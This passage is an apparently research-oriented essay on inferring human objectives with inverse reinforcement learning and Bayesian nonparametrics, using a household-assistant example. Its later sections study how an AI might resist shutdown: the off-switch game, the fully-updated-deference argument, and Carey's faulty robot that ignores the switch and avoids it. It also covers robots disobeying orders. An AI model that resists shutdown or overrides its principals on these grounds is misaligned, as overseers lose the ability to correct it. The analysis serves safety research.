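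If the assistant sees the same person make two independent choices each evening, it can rule out a single reward function. The person washes up both times on 49% of evenings, whereas one mildly tidy resident would do so on 40%. But the assistant still can't determine the two types, because there are three unknowns (each type's probability of washing up and the share of evenings belonging to each type) and the data provide only two independent frequencies. Longer demonstrations help, but a count of clusters is still at best a count of distinguishable kinds of behaviour. For example, the wish for quiet would fall in the same cluster as the mix of tidiness and dinner that produces the same behaviour.

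The most doubtful condition is that the component model is correct. In IRL, the shape of a component comes from the theory of how people choose, so an error in that theory has the same effect as Laplace-distributed data in a model that expects bell curves. For example, a resident might always want a tidy kitchen but be alert on some evenings and tired on others. Tidying has a reward lead of 2 over the alternative. When the resident is alert, η is 2 and they choose to tidy 98% of the time. When they are tired, η is 0.25 and they do so 62% of the time. An assistant that fixes η at 1 can match these evenings only with two reward functions, one with a lead of 4 and one with a lead of 0.5. It therefore reports two objectives, although the resident has only one.

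If tiredness varies continuously, the assistant may need more and more reward functions to fit the records. This is an inference from the theorem by Cai and colleagues, who didn't study reward functions, and it may not hold when behaviour has only a limited number of possible results. If an evening consists of ten yes-or-no choices and only the number of yeses matters, there are eleven possible results, and eleven reward functions are always enough to reproduce their frequencies exactly. The theorem then doesn't apply, and the number of reward functions need not keep growing. Continuous behaviour, such as the path of a robot arm, has no such limit.

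The other gap is that mixtures of bell curves can approximate almost any distribution, while mixtures of reward functions over a few features can't approximate every pattern of behaviour. For example, if the state doesn't record the last choice, they can't capture a resident who strictly alternates between tidying and cooking. In such cases the estimated number of objectives might stop at a wrong finite number. Either way, habits the choice model leaves out can appear as extra objectives. Laidlaw and colleagues' comparison of real builders with Boltzmann-rational ones suggests the choice model leaves out a lot.

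### When the number affects a decision

The assistant often doesn't need to know the number of objectives. If it plans for the average of its reward functions, weighted by their shares, a spurious objective with a share of 0.1% can change the expected value of a plan by at most 0.1% of the gap between the best and worst outcomes. Splitting a real objective in two does little harm if the same action is best under both halves, as it would be for the tired resident. For decisions like these, the large clusters are enough, and Ascolani's result is reassuring provided the model of behaviour is nearly right.

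The number of objectives matters when each one gets equal weight, as in Ma and colleagues' reward. An assistant that weighted every inferred objective equally when setting the thermostat would count the tired resident twice. The number also matters if the assistant uses past growth in the number to predict how many new objectives to expect. That growth may reflect α or a poor model of how residents choose, and neither is evidence about what residents will want next year.

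Deleting small clusters is risky when the stakes are high. Suppose a nephew with a nut allergy visits on five evenings out of 10,000. His cluster may be no larger than the spurious ones, so a rule that deletes small clusters could also delete the evidence of his allergy. The assistant would have to look at what each small cluster implies, or ask about it.

An experiment could test whether imperfect models of choice inflate the number of objectives inferred. Researchers would assign each participant one of three objectives, pay them according to how well they achieve it, and collect several thousand demonstrations in a continuous task. The clustering tests by Choi and Kim and by Katupilla and Lakshminath used far too few demonstrations to test this. The researchers would then fit the same models to nested subsets of the data, as Cai and colleagues did with genes, once with the Boltzmann formula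 and once with a choice model trained on other people. Simulated Boltzmann-rational participants would serve as a control.

If the inferred number of objectives rose with the amount of human data but stayed near three for the simulated participants, the choice model would be the likely cause of the rise. If the rise stopped with the trained choice model, that would confirm it. The researchers should also record how much of the data falls outside the three largest clusters and whether the extra clusters change what the agent does. If the extra clusters don't change its behavior, a designer could accept the wrong number and work on the choice model only where it affects decisions.

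## Does behaviour reveal which objective is the true one?

An assistant that knows it serves one resident with one objective doesn't have to infer how many residents or objectives there are, but it still has to find out what the objective is. Statisticians have proved that Bayesian learners converge on the truth under fairly general conditions. Whether a broad enough prior and enough evenings of observation will reveal the resident's objective depends on what "the truth" refers to in those theorems.

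### Two guarantees of convergence

Doob's theorem is the more general. Suppose each evening's observation $X_i$ is an independent draw from a distribution $P_\theta$ that depends on the objective θ, and let Π be the prior. For every true objective $\theta_0$ outside some set with prior probability zero,

$$\Pi(B \mid X_1, \dots, X_n) \to 1 \quad \text{for every neighbourhood } B \text{ of } \theta_0$$

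Miller (2018), in *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem*, proves the theorem in full. The proof requires that different values of θ produce different distributions of data, a condition that is easy to overlook. It uses long-run frequencies in an infinite record to identify $P_\theta$, then recovers θ from $P_\theta$. If two objectives lead to the same behaviour, θ cannot be recovered this way.

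The set of exceptions, which includes any objective missing from the hypothesis space, can also be large. If θ has finitely many dimensions, a designer can spread the prior over all of them and confine the exceptions to a set with zero volume. Miller warns that when θ has infinitely many dimensions, the set of exceptions can be large even if the prior seems well chosen.

Schwartz's theorem has no such exceptions, provided that the prior gives some probability to every Kullback–Leibler neighbourhood of the true distribution $P_0$:

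$$\Pi\big(P : \mathrm{KL}(P_0 \,\|\, P) < \delta\big) > 0 \quad \text{for every } \delta > 0$$

There must also be statistical tests that can distinguish $P_0$ from distributions outside any given neighbourhood of it. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. In an example from *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits*, the data fall in an interval of length one whose position is unknown. Shifting the interval slightly makes some observations impossible, so the divergence is infinite and no prior meets Schwartz's condition. The posterior still concentrates around the true interval.

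### Broad priors that fail

A prior can include the truth in its support and still lead the learner away from it. David Freedman published the first well-known example in 1963, but it required a prior built with knowledge of the truth, so critics could dismiss it as bad luck. Freedman's 1965 version doesn't. Suppose the assistant counts the items in the sink each evening, with no upper limit, and has the prior

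$$\Pi = \tfrac12\,\Pi_0 + \tfrac12\,\delta_Q$$

The prior puts half its weight on a single wrong distribution $Q$, which allows every number. The other half, $\Pi_0$, covers only distributions that rule out at least one number. These can approximate any distribution as closely as desired, since ruling out a million very unlikely numbers changes almost nothing. But if every number is possible, each one eventually turns up and eliminates the distributions that ruled it out. For a suitable $\Pi_0$, all the posterior probability ends up on $Q$.

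Freedman also proved that the set of combinations of truth and prior for which the posterior converges is topologically small. This doesn't contradict Doob, because a topologically small set can still have prior probability one.

Persi Diaconis and Freedman found a more troubling case in 1986, because their prior looks like one that a careful statistician might choose. The data are measurements of an unknown location θ with symmetric errors:

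$$X_i = \theta + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim F$$

*The semiparametric Bernstein-von Mises theorem for models with symmetric error* (2015) describes a model in which θ has a normal prior and $F$ comes from a symmetrised Dirichlet process. The base measure of that process is a Cauchy distribution, which resembles a bell curve with very heavy tails. For some error distributions, the posterior for θ never settles on the true location.

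Suppose a resident would like to eat at seven, but work makes dinner either about two hours early or about two hours late. Because exact dinner times never repeat, the Cauchy curve effectively becomes the likelihood. If its scale is one hour, every pair of one early and one late dinner favours a preferred time 1.73 hours from seven over seven itself, by 25 to 16. The assistant becomes confident that the resident prefers about 5:16 if more dinners have been early, or about 8:44 if more have been late. It reaches the wrong answer because its designers tried to assume little about how the resident's behaviour departs from the resident's wishes.

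Linero (2026), in *A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency*, describes a mistake that came up in a real analysis. The model puts a Dirichlet process directly on continuous data and a prior on α. A Dirichlet process produces repeats unless α is large, so data without repeats push α upwards, which gives the base measure $H$ more weight. If the prior on α is exponential with rate $c$, the posterior converges on

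$$\frac{P_0 + tH}{1+t}, \qquad \text{where } \frac1t - \log\Big(1+\frac1t\Big) = c$$

With $c = 1$, $t$ is about 0.47, so the base measure keeps 32% of the weight however much data arrives. With a half-Cauchy prior on α, the base measure keeps all the weight, and with a half-normal prior, the posterior converges on the true distribution. Schwartz's theorem doesn't apply here, because every draw from a Dirichlet process is discrete and therefore infinitely far in Kullback–Leibler divergence from a continuous true distribution.

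Designers can avoid these failures. Linero's failure doesn't affect Dirichlet process mixtures such as Choi and Kim's, where the process generates hidden reward functions instead of the observations. If each observation has finitely many possible results, such as washing up or cooking, any prior with the true frequencies in its support meets Schwartz's condition. It is riskier to patch a prior by adding weight on exactly the truths where convergence fails. Doob's theorem would then cover those truths, but *Nonparametric Bayesian Classification* notes that this can destroy convergence at others.

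### Different rewards, identical behaviour

Even in the best case, the posterior concentrates only on the set of objectives that predict the resident's behaviour. Within that set, the odds between objectives remain at their prior values, as they did under Solomonoff's prediction bound.

Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described the best-known way to build such a set in 1999. Give every state $s$ an arbitrary number Φ(s), its potential, and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

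$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here γ is the discount factor, so a reward one step later counts γ times as much. The potential added at one step cancels with the potential subtracted at the next, and only the starting state's potential remains. The value of every action in state $s$ therefore falls by the same amount, Φ(s). This change, known as potential shaping, does not affect the Boltzmann probabilities, which depend only on differences between the actions' values.

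Take γ = 0.9 and suppose that washing up costs effort worth 5. One resident enjoys having a clean kitchen and gets 1 for each evening that starts with one. Setting Φ to 10 for a clean kitchen and 0 for a dirty one turns this into the reward function of someone who enjoys the act of cleaning and hates making a mess:

| What happens in the evening | Enjoys a clean kitchen | Enjoys cleaning |
|---|---|---|
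| Clean kitchen stays clean | 1 | 0 |
| Clean kitchen gets dirty | 1 | −9 |
| Resident cleans a dirty kitchen | −5 | 4 |
| Dirty kitchen stays dirty | 0 | 0 |

If the kitchen starts dirty, washing up once and then keeping it clean is worth −5 + 0.9 × 10 = 4 to the first resident and 4 to the second, and the two behave identically forever. But suppose an assistant plans with a discount factor of 0.5. Under the first reward function, washing up is now worth −5 + 0.5 × 2 = −4, so the assistant leaves the dishes. Under the second, it is still worth 4, so the assistant washes them.

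*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) stresses that this ambiguity comes from the model, not from any particular algorithm. Researchers often deal with it by using a normalisation, a rule that picks one reward function from each set, as *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) does. One common rule sets the reward of one designated action to zero in every state. If that action is leaving the kitchen as it is, the rule picks "enjoys cleaning" whichever resident the assistant is watching.

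Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out the complete set of reward changes that leave a Boltzmann-rational person's behaviour the same. The set includes one more kind, which moves reward between the outcomes of an action while keeping the expected reward the same. Suppose the dishwasher breaks down on one run in ten. A reward of 1 for each run has the same expected value as a reward of 10 for each breakdown, so a resident would use the dishwasher equally often with either reward. But an assistant that inferred the reward for breakdowns would have a reason to cause them.

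They proved that two reward functions produce the same Boltzmann-rational behaviour exactly when they differ by potential shaping and this kind of redistribution. If an assistant acts in the same environment as the resident it watched, with the same discount factor, then every reward function that fits the resident's behaviour ranks all possible policies in the same order, so the assistant can use any of them. If the environment or the discount factor changes at all, this is no longer guaranteed, and some of these reward functions are then a distance of 1 apart on Skalse and Abate's scale, which is the greatest distance possible. An assistant's environment will usually differ from the resident's, because the assistant can do things that the resident can't.

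### Separating wishes from mistakes

So far the assistant has known how the resident chooses. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's biases. The assistant sees only the resulting policy:

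$$p(R) = \pi$$

Any reward function $R$ is compatible with any policy $\pi$, because some planner turns $R$ into $\pi$. An assistant could therefore predict the resident perfectly and still have learned nothing about $R$.

The usual remedy is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes things worse, because some absurd explanations are among the simplest:

- The resident wants nothing and just follows π.
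- The resident gets a reward for each action that π prescribes, and greedily collects it.
- The resident gets a penalty for each action that π prescribes, and greedily seeks penalties.

Each absurd explanation needs only a description of π and a few extra lines of code. No explanation can be much simpler than that, because any pair $(p, R)$ already contains enough information to produce π. Even if wishes are the best way to compress behaviour, and the shortest program for π uses the resident's wishes and biases internally, the absurd explanations can include that whole program.

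Suppose the shortest description of the policy takes 1,000 bits, an absurd explanation takes 1,010, and a sensible account of the resident's wishes and biases takes 1,200. A simplicity prior then favours the absurd explanation over the sensible one by $2^{190}$ to 1, or about $10^{57}$ to 1, and no behaviour can change these odds. The figure of 1,200 is the weak point, because the claim that sensible explanations are much longer is a conjecture. The paper supports it by pointing to how much detail an account of human bias requires. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a sensible planner would have to include the size of each effect.

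Another part of the argument doesn't depend on the conjecture. If $(p, R)$ fits the behaviour, so does a resident who wants the opposite and plans in the opposite way. Describing this second resident takes only two more minus signs, which add almost nothing to the length, so a preference for simplicity can't distinguish a reward function from its negative. As with other universal priors, a different choice of programming language could reverse this, but the language would have to be designed to favour the reward function its designers already wanted.

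If the assistant can't rule out any reward function, an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and others implies that any policy it follows will have at least half the maximum possible regret under one of them.

Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that the task is hopeless. People judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree, so they must share assumptions that don't come from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions and suggest looking for a minimal set.

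Suppose only that in every state the resident takes each action with some probability and takes the best action most often. Skalse and Abate show that an assistant that fits the Boltzmann formula will then find the resident's best policy in that environment, even if the formula is wrong in every other respect. The assumption rules out the resident who plans backwards. But this policy is to do whatever the resident does most often, which the assistant could have learned by imitation. The assumption also fails where help would be most valuable, such as for a resident who scrolls through a phone until midnight on most evenings and wishes they hadn't.

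### How wrong can the model of choice be?

Most IRL methods make much stronger assumptions than that, so it matters how an error in them affects the inferred reward. Skalse and Abate answer this for a learner that uses the Boltzmann formula and has unlimited data:

| Error in the learner's model | Effect on the inferred reward |
|---|---|
| Wrong value of η | Ranks all policies correctly |
| Wrong formula, but the best action is still the most likely | Gets the best policy right, but may rank others wrongly |
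| Discount factor slightly wrong | Distance from the true reward can be 0.5 or nearly so |
| Effects of actions slightly wrong | Distance from the true reward can be 0.5 or nearly so |

A distance of 0.5 means the two reward functions are almost unrelated. A learner that assumes people always act optimally has no protection against any error.

The last two rows are worrying because nobody knows a resident's discount factor exactly. The resident may not even have a fixed one, since psychologists find that hyperbolic discounting, in which the discount rate falls with delay, describes people better. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) studies that case.

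These are worst-case results, however, so they rule out a guarantee but don't establish how large the error usually is. Skalse and Abate also prove that small changes in the observed behaviour can lead to large errors, but their proof relies on people who are almost indifferent to everything, and they consider such people unlikely. In experiments, Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan found that wrong models of choice can cause large errors, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. Better models of people are therefore worth building, although the learner gets no automatic warning when its model is bad. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that even with a bad model, the calculation still produces a well-defined reward function, which need not be the person's own.

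The ambiguity in the first row is harmless when an assistant serves one resident, but it matters when the assistant serves several and has to decide whose wish comes first. *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025) points out that behaviour depends only on the ratio of reward to randomness, so a resident who cares twice as much behaves exactly like one whose choices are half as random.

The same difficulty affects systems that learn from comparisons. The standard Bradley–Terry model assumes that the log-odds of preferring one option to another equal the difference in their rewards. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, adds attention to this model:

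$$\text{log-odds} = \text{default} + \beta \times \text{difference in reward}$$

Here β measures how much attention the person pays to what matters in that comparison, and the default covers habits such as picking the first option. If people split evenly between two options, the options may be about equally good, or one may be much better in a way that few people notice.

In Xing's main example, three options A, B and C are worth 2, 1 and 0. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and 88% prefer B to C, because C's flaw is only obvious beside B. The majority prefers the better option in every pair. But when each pair appears equally often, the Bradley–Terry model in effect ranks options by their average share of the votes, which is 60% for A and 64% for B, so it puts B first. More votes in the same proportions increase the model's confidence in this wrong ranking.

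A more flexible model can't solve the problem by itself. Xing proves that any set of rewards fits any set of comparison probabilities, given suitable defaults. Low attention also increases the amount of data needed, even when β is known and there are no defaults. The number of comparisons needed to tell which of two options is better grows as $1/\beta^2$, so a tenth of the attention requires a hundred times as many.

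### Objectives that change

Doob's and Schwartz's theorems assume independent observations from one fixed distribution. Bayesian models often make the weaker assumption of exchangeability, which means that the order of the observations doesn't matter. Both assumptions fail if the objective changes. Suppose the resident wants quiet for fifty evenings, washing up on 70% of them, and then cares only about an early dinner for fifty more, washing up on 27%. The overall rate is 48.5%, so a model with one fixed objective would infer that the resident hardly cares either way, which was true in neither period. *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (2008) extends Doob's theorem to some cases in which the distribution varies between observations, but also gives an example in which the extension fails.

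The assistant's actions can also change what it sees. If it washes the dishes every afternoon, it will never again see the resident choose between the dishes and dinner. It can account for this by modelling its own actions, but it still won't have the evidence those choices would have provided.

The problem is harder when the assistant changes what the resident wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) represents this with a Dynamic Reward Markov decision process, in which the parameter θ of the person's reward function can change over time and the agent's actions can influence it. The same event can then have different values depending on which of the person's reward functions is used to evaluate it.

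For example, a resident now assigns a value of 5 to a late dinner and 3 to an early one. After a month of early dinners, the resident would assign 8 to an early dinner and 2 to a late one. The assistant should serve dinner late if it maximises the resident's current preferences, but early if it maximises the preferences that early dinners would create. Even if it identified both reward functions perfectly, it could not learn which one to maximise by observing more behaviour.

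The paper compares eight ways of defining alignment in such cases. Each either fails to prevent undesirable influence or is too risk-averse to be practical. One cautious criterion, Pareto-unambiguous desirability, accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as doing nothing under every version of the person's reward function. If doing nothing means dinner stays late, early dinners fail this test. So would encouraging the resident to keep up physiotherapy exercises that they hate now but would be grateful for in a year. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) concludes that alignment is underdetermined without assumptions about which changing preferences should count. It proposes aligning AI systems partly with the way people's evaluations develop.

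### Objectives that are not reward functions

There may also be no true reward function to find. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues against treating preferences as basic when describing people, learning what they value, or deciding what an AI system should do. A resident might wash up because they think a considerate parent should, but might act differently if asked to think about what they owe a tired partner. An assistant could summarise the resident's past behaviour with a reward function, but that function might no longer fit once the resident had thought about it.

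The usual defence is that a reward function only has to be a good enough summary for the decisions at hand. In a kitchen it often will be, but behaviour may not reveal when it isn't. Xing analysed votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers, and found cycles too large to be sampling noise. In a simple cycle, people tend to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no single scale of reward can represent. The voters may have no single scale, but Xing shows that people who do have one can also produce cyclic patterns if their attention varies between comparisons, so the votes alone are consistent with both explanations.

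### Evidence that narrows the set

Watching a person in more than one environment helps distinguish reward functions that predict the same behaviour in the first. A resident who enjoys having a clean kitchen won't bother to wash up on the night before moving out, but a resident who enjoys cleaning will. Replacing the unreliable dishwasher with one that never breaks down would similarly reveal a resident who was hoping for breakdowns. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a proof that an inferred reward function is certain to transfer to new environments if the training environments differ enough. Here, that means their transition matrices, which give the probability of each outcome of each action, are linearly independent. The guarantee holds even if the learner hasn't identified the exact reward function.

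*Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) considers an easier goal than recovering another player's exact reward, which is to find a reward that would lead to nearly the same responses. It finds that observing a single fixed pair of policies can be insufficient even for this.

Varied environments don't answer Armstrong and Mindermann, because a resident with opposite wishes who plans backwards would act the same way in every environment.

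Questions let the assistant explore environments that never occur. Asking "Would you still wash up on your last night here?" is much easier than waiting for the resident to move out. To interpret the answers, the assistant needs a separate model of how people respond, and Xing argues that choosing questions cleverly can't make up for people's inattention. Slower or better-presented comparisons could make people more attentive, and response times and eye movements can provide information that the answers lack. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) addresses the mismatch between people and the learner's model by influencing people to express preferences in the way the model assumes.

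Stated reasons can be even stronger evidence. Under the universal prior, the odds were 8 to 1 for the mix of tidiness and dinner over the wish for quiet, and they were the same after a thousand evenings. If the resident says, "I'm washing up by hand so I don't wake the baby", and the assistant considers this fifty times as likely from someone who wants quiet as from someone who wants the mix, the odds become about 6 to 1 for quiet.

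The figure of fifty depends on assuming that people usually give their real reasons. Behaviour can't establish this, since speech is also behaviour and a planner might misreport every wish. This is the kind of normative assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann call for. It is reasonable, though they cite evidence that even the order of questions can change how people describe their own values. The assistant must also be able to represent the reason, which it can't do without a concept of noise.

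Even from an honest reason, the assistant can't tell how much the resident values quiet compared with a clean floor. It could learn that by asking about trade-offs, such as whether the resident would accept a dirty floor for a week in return for one undisturbed night. With enough answers, it could work out the relative importance of everything this resident wants. It still couldn't tell whether the resident's need for quiet matters more than a housemate's need for an early dinner, because each person's answers only compare that person's own wishes.

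## Does probability reserved for unforeseen objectives make an agent cautious?

An assistant that can't learn everything a resident wants might still behave well if it always allows for the possibility that it has missed something. It would ask before doing anything drastic, wait for the answer and accept correction. A Dirichlet process does allow for this, because its novelty probability never reaches zero, but that probability affects behaviour only through the rule the assistant uses to choose its actions.

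### The off-switch game

The standard argument that uncertainty makes a machine accept correction comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot is considering an action that is worth $U$ to a person, but it doesn't know $U$. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of zero, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The robot's incentive to wait is the difference between the value of waiting and the value of its best alternative:

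$$\Delta = E[\pi(U)\,U] - \max\{E[U],\,0\}$$

Here $\pi(U)$ is the probability that the person allows the action. A rational person allows it only when it does some good, so a robot that waits for the person's decision keeps the good outcomes and avoids the bad ones.

Suppose the assistant believes that vacuuming is worth 1 to the resident with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1. Vacuuming at once has an expected value of 0.4. Waiting has an expected value of 0.9, because the resident would allow the vacuuming only if it were worth 1. The advantage of waiting over the better of acting at once and switching off, Δ, is therefore 0.5. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that Δ is never negative if the person is rational, and that it is positive whenever the assistant thinks the action might help and might harm. This result requires the assistant to treat the person's decision as evidence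 about $U$. If the switch could be tripped only by something unrelated to $U$, such as lightning, Δ would never be positive.

People also make mistakes. If the resident follows the Boltzmann formula with η = 1, they allow welcome vacuuming only 73% of the time, and waiting is worth 0.65, so the assistant still waits. But if it is 99% sure that the resident would welcome vacuuming, acting at once is worth 0.94 and waiting only 0.72, so it vacuums without asking. This can be the right choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car that is driving a toddler to preschool and shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

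Designers can't solve the problem by exaggerating the robot's uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the correct posterior, and that exaggeration reduces its usefulness more when it has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same tradeoff, in which a robot that is too uncertain keeps asking and gets little done. The assistant's caution therefore has to come from doubts justified by what it knows.

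### How fast the novelty probability falls

A simple calculation shows how much caution the restaurant rule can justify. It is original, not a published result. Suppose the assistant could throw out a box of old papers. Every objective it has seen so far values the extra space at $g$, and any unforeseen objective would count the act as a loss of $L$. After $n$ evenings, the novelty probability is α/(n + α), so the assistant refrains only if

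$$\frac{\alpha}{n+\alpha}\,L > \frac{n}{n+\alpha}\,g, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad L > \frac{n}{\alpha}\,g$$

With α = 1, the novelty probability is 0.05 after 19 evenings, and the assistant keeps the papers only if $L$ exceeds 19$g$. After 999 evenings the probability is 0.001, and $L$ must exceed 999$g$. In the meantime, the assistant has only watched more evenings of dishes and dinner and has learned nothing about the papers.

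A Pitman–Yor process with α = 1 and a discount of 0.5 loses its caution more slowly. These figures use its average novelty probability:

| Evenings | Dirichlet: novelty probability | Dirichlet: loss needed | Pitman–Yor: novelty probability | Pitman–Yor: loss needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 5% | 19g | 25% | 3g |
| 999 | 0.1% | 999g | 3.6% | 27g |
| 9,999 | 0.01% | 9,999g | 1.1% | 88g |

The averages assume a household that keeps producing new objectives, about 69 of them in 999 evenings. If the assistant has seen only two objectives in that time, the Pitman–Yor novelty probability is 0.2% and the loss must exceed 499$g$. The discount therefore protects a household with settled habits much less. Putting a prior on α reduces the protection further, because settled habits also push α towards zero.

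A defender of the Dirichlet process has a strong objection to this calculation, which looks only one evening ahead although the papers will be gone for good. With α = 1, the probability that at least one new objective appears in the next $m$ evenings is $m/(n+m)$. After 999 evenings, the probability for the following year is 27%. If a single new objective would turn the act into a loss, the assistant should keep the papers whenever $L$ exceeds 2.7$g$. An assistant that considers the whole period its act will affect is far more cautious than one that uses only the probability of a new objective tonight. It still grows bolder with experience, since the threshold for a one-year horizon rises in proportion to $n$.

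### When unforeseen wishes cancel out

So far, every unforeseen objective has counted the act as a loss. Few base measures imply this. A common choice is to draw the weight on each feature from a bell curve centred on zero, as Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, did in their simulations. If an act $a$ has features φ(a) and reward is a weighted sum of features, its expected reward on the next evening is

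$$E[r(a)] = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n+\alpha}\, w_k\cdot\phi(a) \;+\; \frac{\alpha}{n+\alpha}\, E_H[w]\cdot\phi(a)$$

where $w_k$ are the weights of cluster $k$ and $E_H[w]$ is the mean of the base measure. If that mean is zero, the last term disappears for every act. What remains is the value that an assistant with no novelty probability would calculate, multiplied by $n/(n+\alpha)$. Multiplying the value of every option by the same positive number doesn't change which is best.

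This calculation is also original. Even with a novelty probability of 50%, the assistant would make the same choice as with a novelty probability of zero. It plans for the posterior mean, and for every possible resident who would be horrified to lose the papers, the base measure contains an equally probable one who would be just as delighted, so the two cancel out. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that planning for the mean is enough only if the agent can't learn more about its reward function.

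Designers could avoid the cancellation by choosing a base measure with a nonzero mean. They might assume, for example, that destroying something is usually a loss under unforeseen objectives. This is plausible, because people tend to keep things for a reason, but it is an assumption about what the unforeseen objectives are like, and the Dirichlet process only determines how probable they are.

Caution can also come from the value of information. Suppose the value of throwing out the papers under an unforeseen objective is drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 10$g$. Asking a rational resident first lets the assistant avoid all the negative values, which is worth about 4$g$ when the objective is new. Averaged over new and familiar objectives, asking is worth about 0.2$g$ after 19 evenings and 0.004$g$ after 999. If residents wrongly refuse one welcome act in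 a hundred, those refusals lose about 0.01$g$ per question, so the assistant stops asking after roughly 400 evenings.

### Uncertainty that runs out

Some critics think an agent with a much better prior would also stop deferring. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes their argument as a response by MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, to Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley.

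Suppose an AI gives some probability to each of three utility functions and believes that people tend to act on the right one. If its only options were to maximise the current probability-weighted average of the three or to let people switch it off and pursue their own aims, it might prefer to be switched off. But it can also watch people until it has learned all it can about which function is right, and then maximise the updated average. If the AI is much more capable than people, this looks better whichever function is right. Any remaining uncertainty makes no difference, because the AI can still maximise the average. An AI that foresees this has a reason to avoid being switched off now.

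Making the AI believe that people's behaviour is weak evidence about the right function wouldn't help, because the AI would then have little reason to defer to them. Uncertainty about the wrong thing doesn't help either. Astral Codex Ten describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI is unsure which colour that is, but finding out would never make it doubt that it should make paperclips.

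Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem. In their game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those sources, and then decide whether to act.

Defenders of assistance games reply that a fully updated AI would be right to resist shutdown if its prior included the true objective and it had interpreted the evidence correctly, because shutting it down would then be worse for people. They see a mistaken prior as a separate problem that any method of learning objectives would face. The reply is correct about the ideal case, but people most need an off switch when the prior is wrong.

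The argument also assumes that the AI can predict what people would decide, or get the same information in another way. Otherwise, an agent that has learned everything it can from one kind of evidence may still have a good reason to ask. Under the universal prior, more evenings of dishes could never change the assistant's odds of 8 to 1 against the wish for quiet, but a resident's refusal could. If the resident is rational, waiting for permission would be worth 0.89 and vacuuming at once would be worth 0.33.

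### Errors the agent doesn't doubt

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines assistance games in which the designers have made a mistake that the robot doesn't know about. In the simplest game, a risky action is worth 2 − 52θ to the person and a safe action is worth 1. The parameter θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the person knows which. One robot in ten has a sign error and calculates the risky action's value as 2 + 52θ, which is higher than the safe action's value whether θ is 0 or 1.

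In 5% of games, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person orders and loses 50. These games lower the person's expected value by 2.5. No game can earn more than 2, so the person's overall expected value is negative. An off switch doesn't help, because the faulty robot is sure that continuing is better and ignores the command to switch off.

If the designers hard-code the robot to obey the switch, the person can order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys, which gives an expected value of 0.9. But if a route exists on which the person never gets to use the switch, the faulty robot takes it. Carey tried to remove this incentive by changing the rewards. A large reward for shutting down led even correctly programmed robots to seek shutdown. A reward meant to make robots indifferent to shutdown failed when avoiding the switch brought a tiny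 benefit.

Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that engineers can verify, so that it works even if the prior or the reward function is wrong. Reserving probability for unforeseen objectives does not replace this module, because the robot might evaluate those objectives with the same faulty code.

Missing features also make a robot less likely to follow orders. In Milli and colleagues' model, a person gives an order at each step, and the robot either follows it or does what it infers the person would prefer. With a correct model, a robot that plans for the posterior mean does at least as well as one that always obeys. It disobeys more as it learns, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person. If the robot's model lacks features that matter to the person, the robot disobeys too often and can do worse than one that always obeys. If the model has irrelevant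 extra features, the robot obeys more than it needs to but still does better than one that always obeys.

Suppose a resident tells the assistant to sweep instead of vacuuming. Sweeping falls halfway between vacuuming and doing nothing on dirt and clutter, the only two features the assistant knows. No weighting of these features makes sweeping the single best choice, so the assistant vacuums. If it also measured noise, some weightings could make sweeping the best choice. Extra features are therefore a better safeguard than a larger α, although someone still has to think of them. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) reports that a robot with an incomplete model of preferences still has some chance of choosing badly, however long it learns.

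Milli and colleagues also proposed a test for missing features. The robot obeys a fixed number of orders, ten in their simulation. For each order, it checks whether it would have chosen the same action using an estimate of the person's preferences based on that order alone. If the two actions often differ, the robot probably lacks a feature and should keep obeying. In simulations, the test helped robots with missing features and did not harm the others.

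Carey gives a counterexample. Suppose a robot represents a good action and a bad one as the same action. The person always orders the good one, so the robot predicts every order and passes the test, but it does the bad one every time.

### Newer off-switch and assistance games

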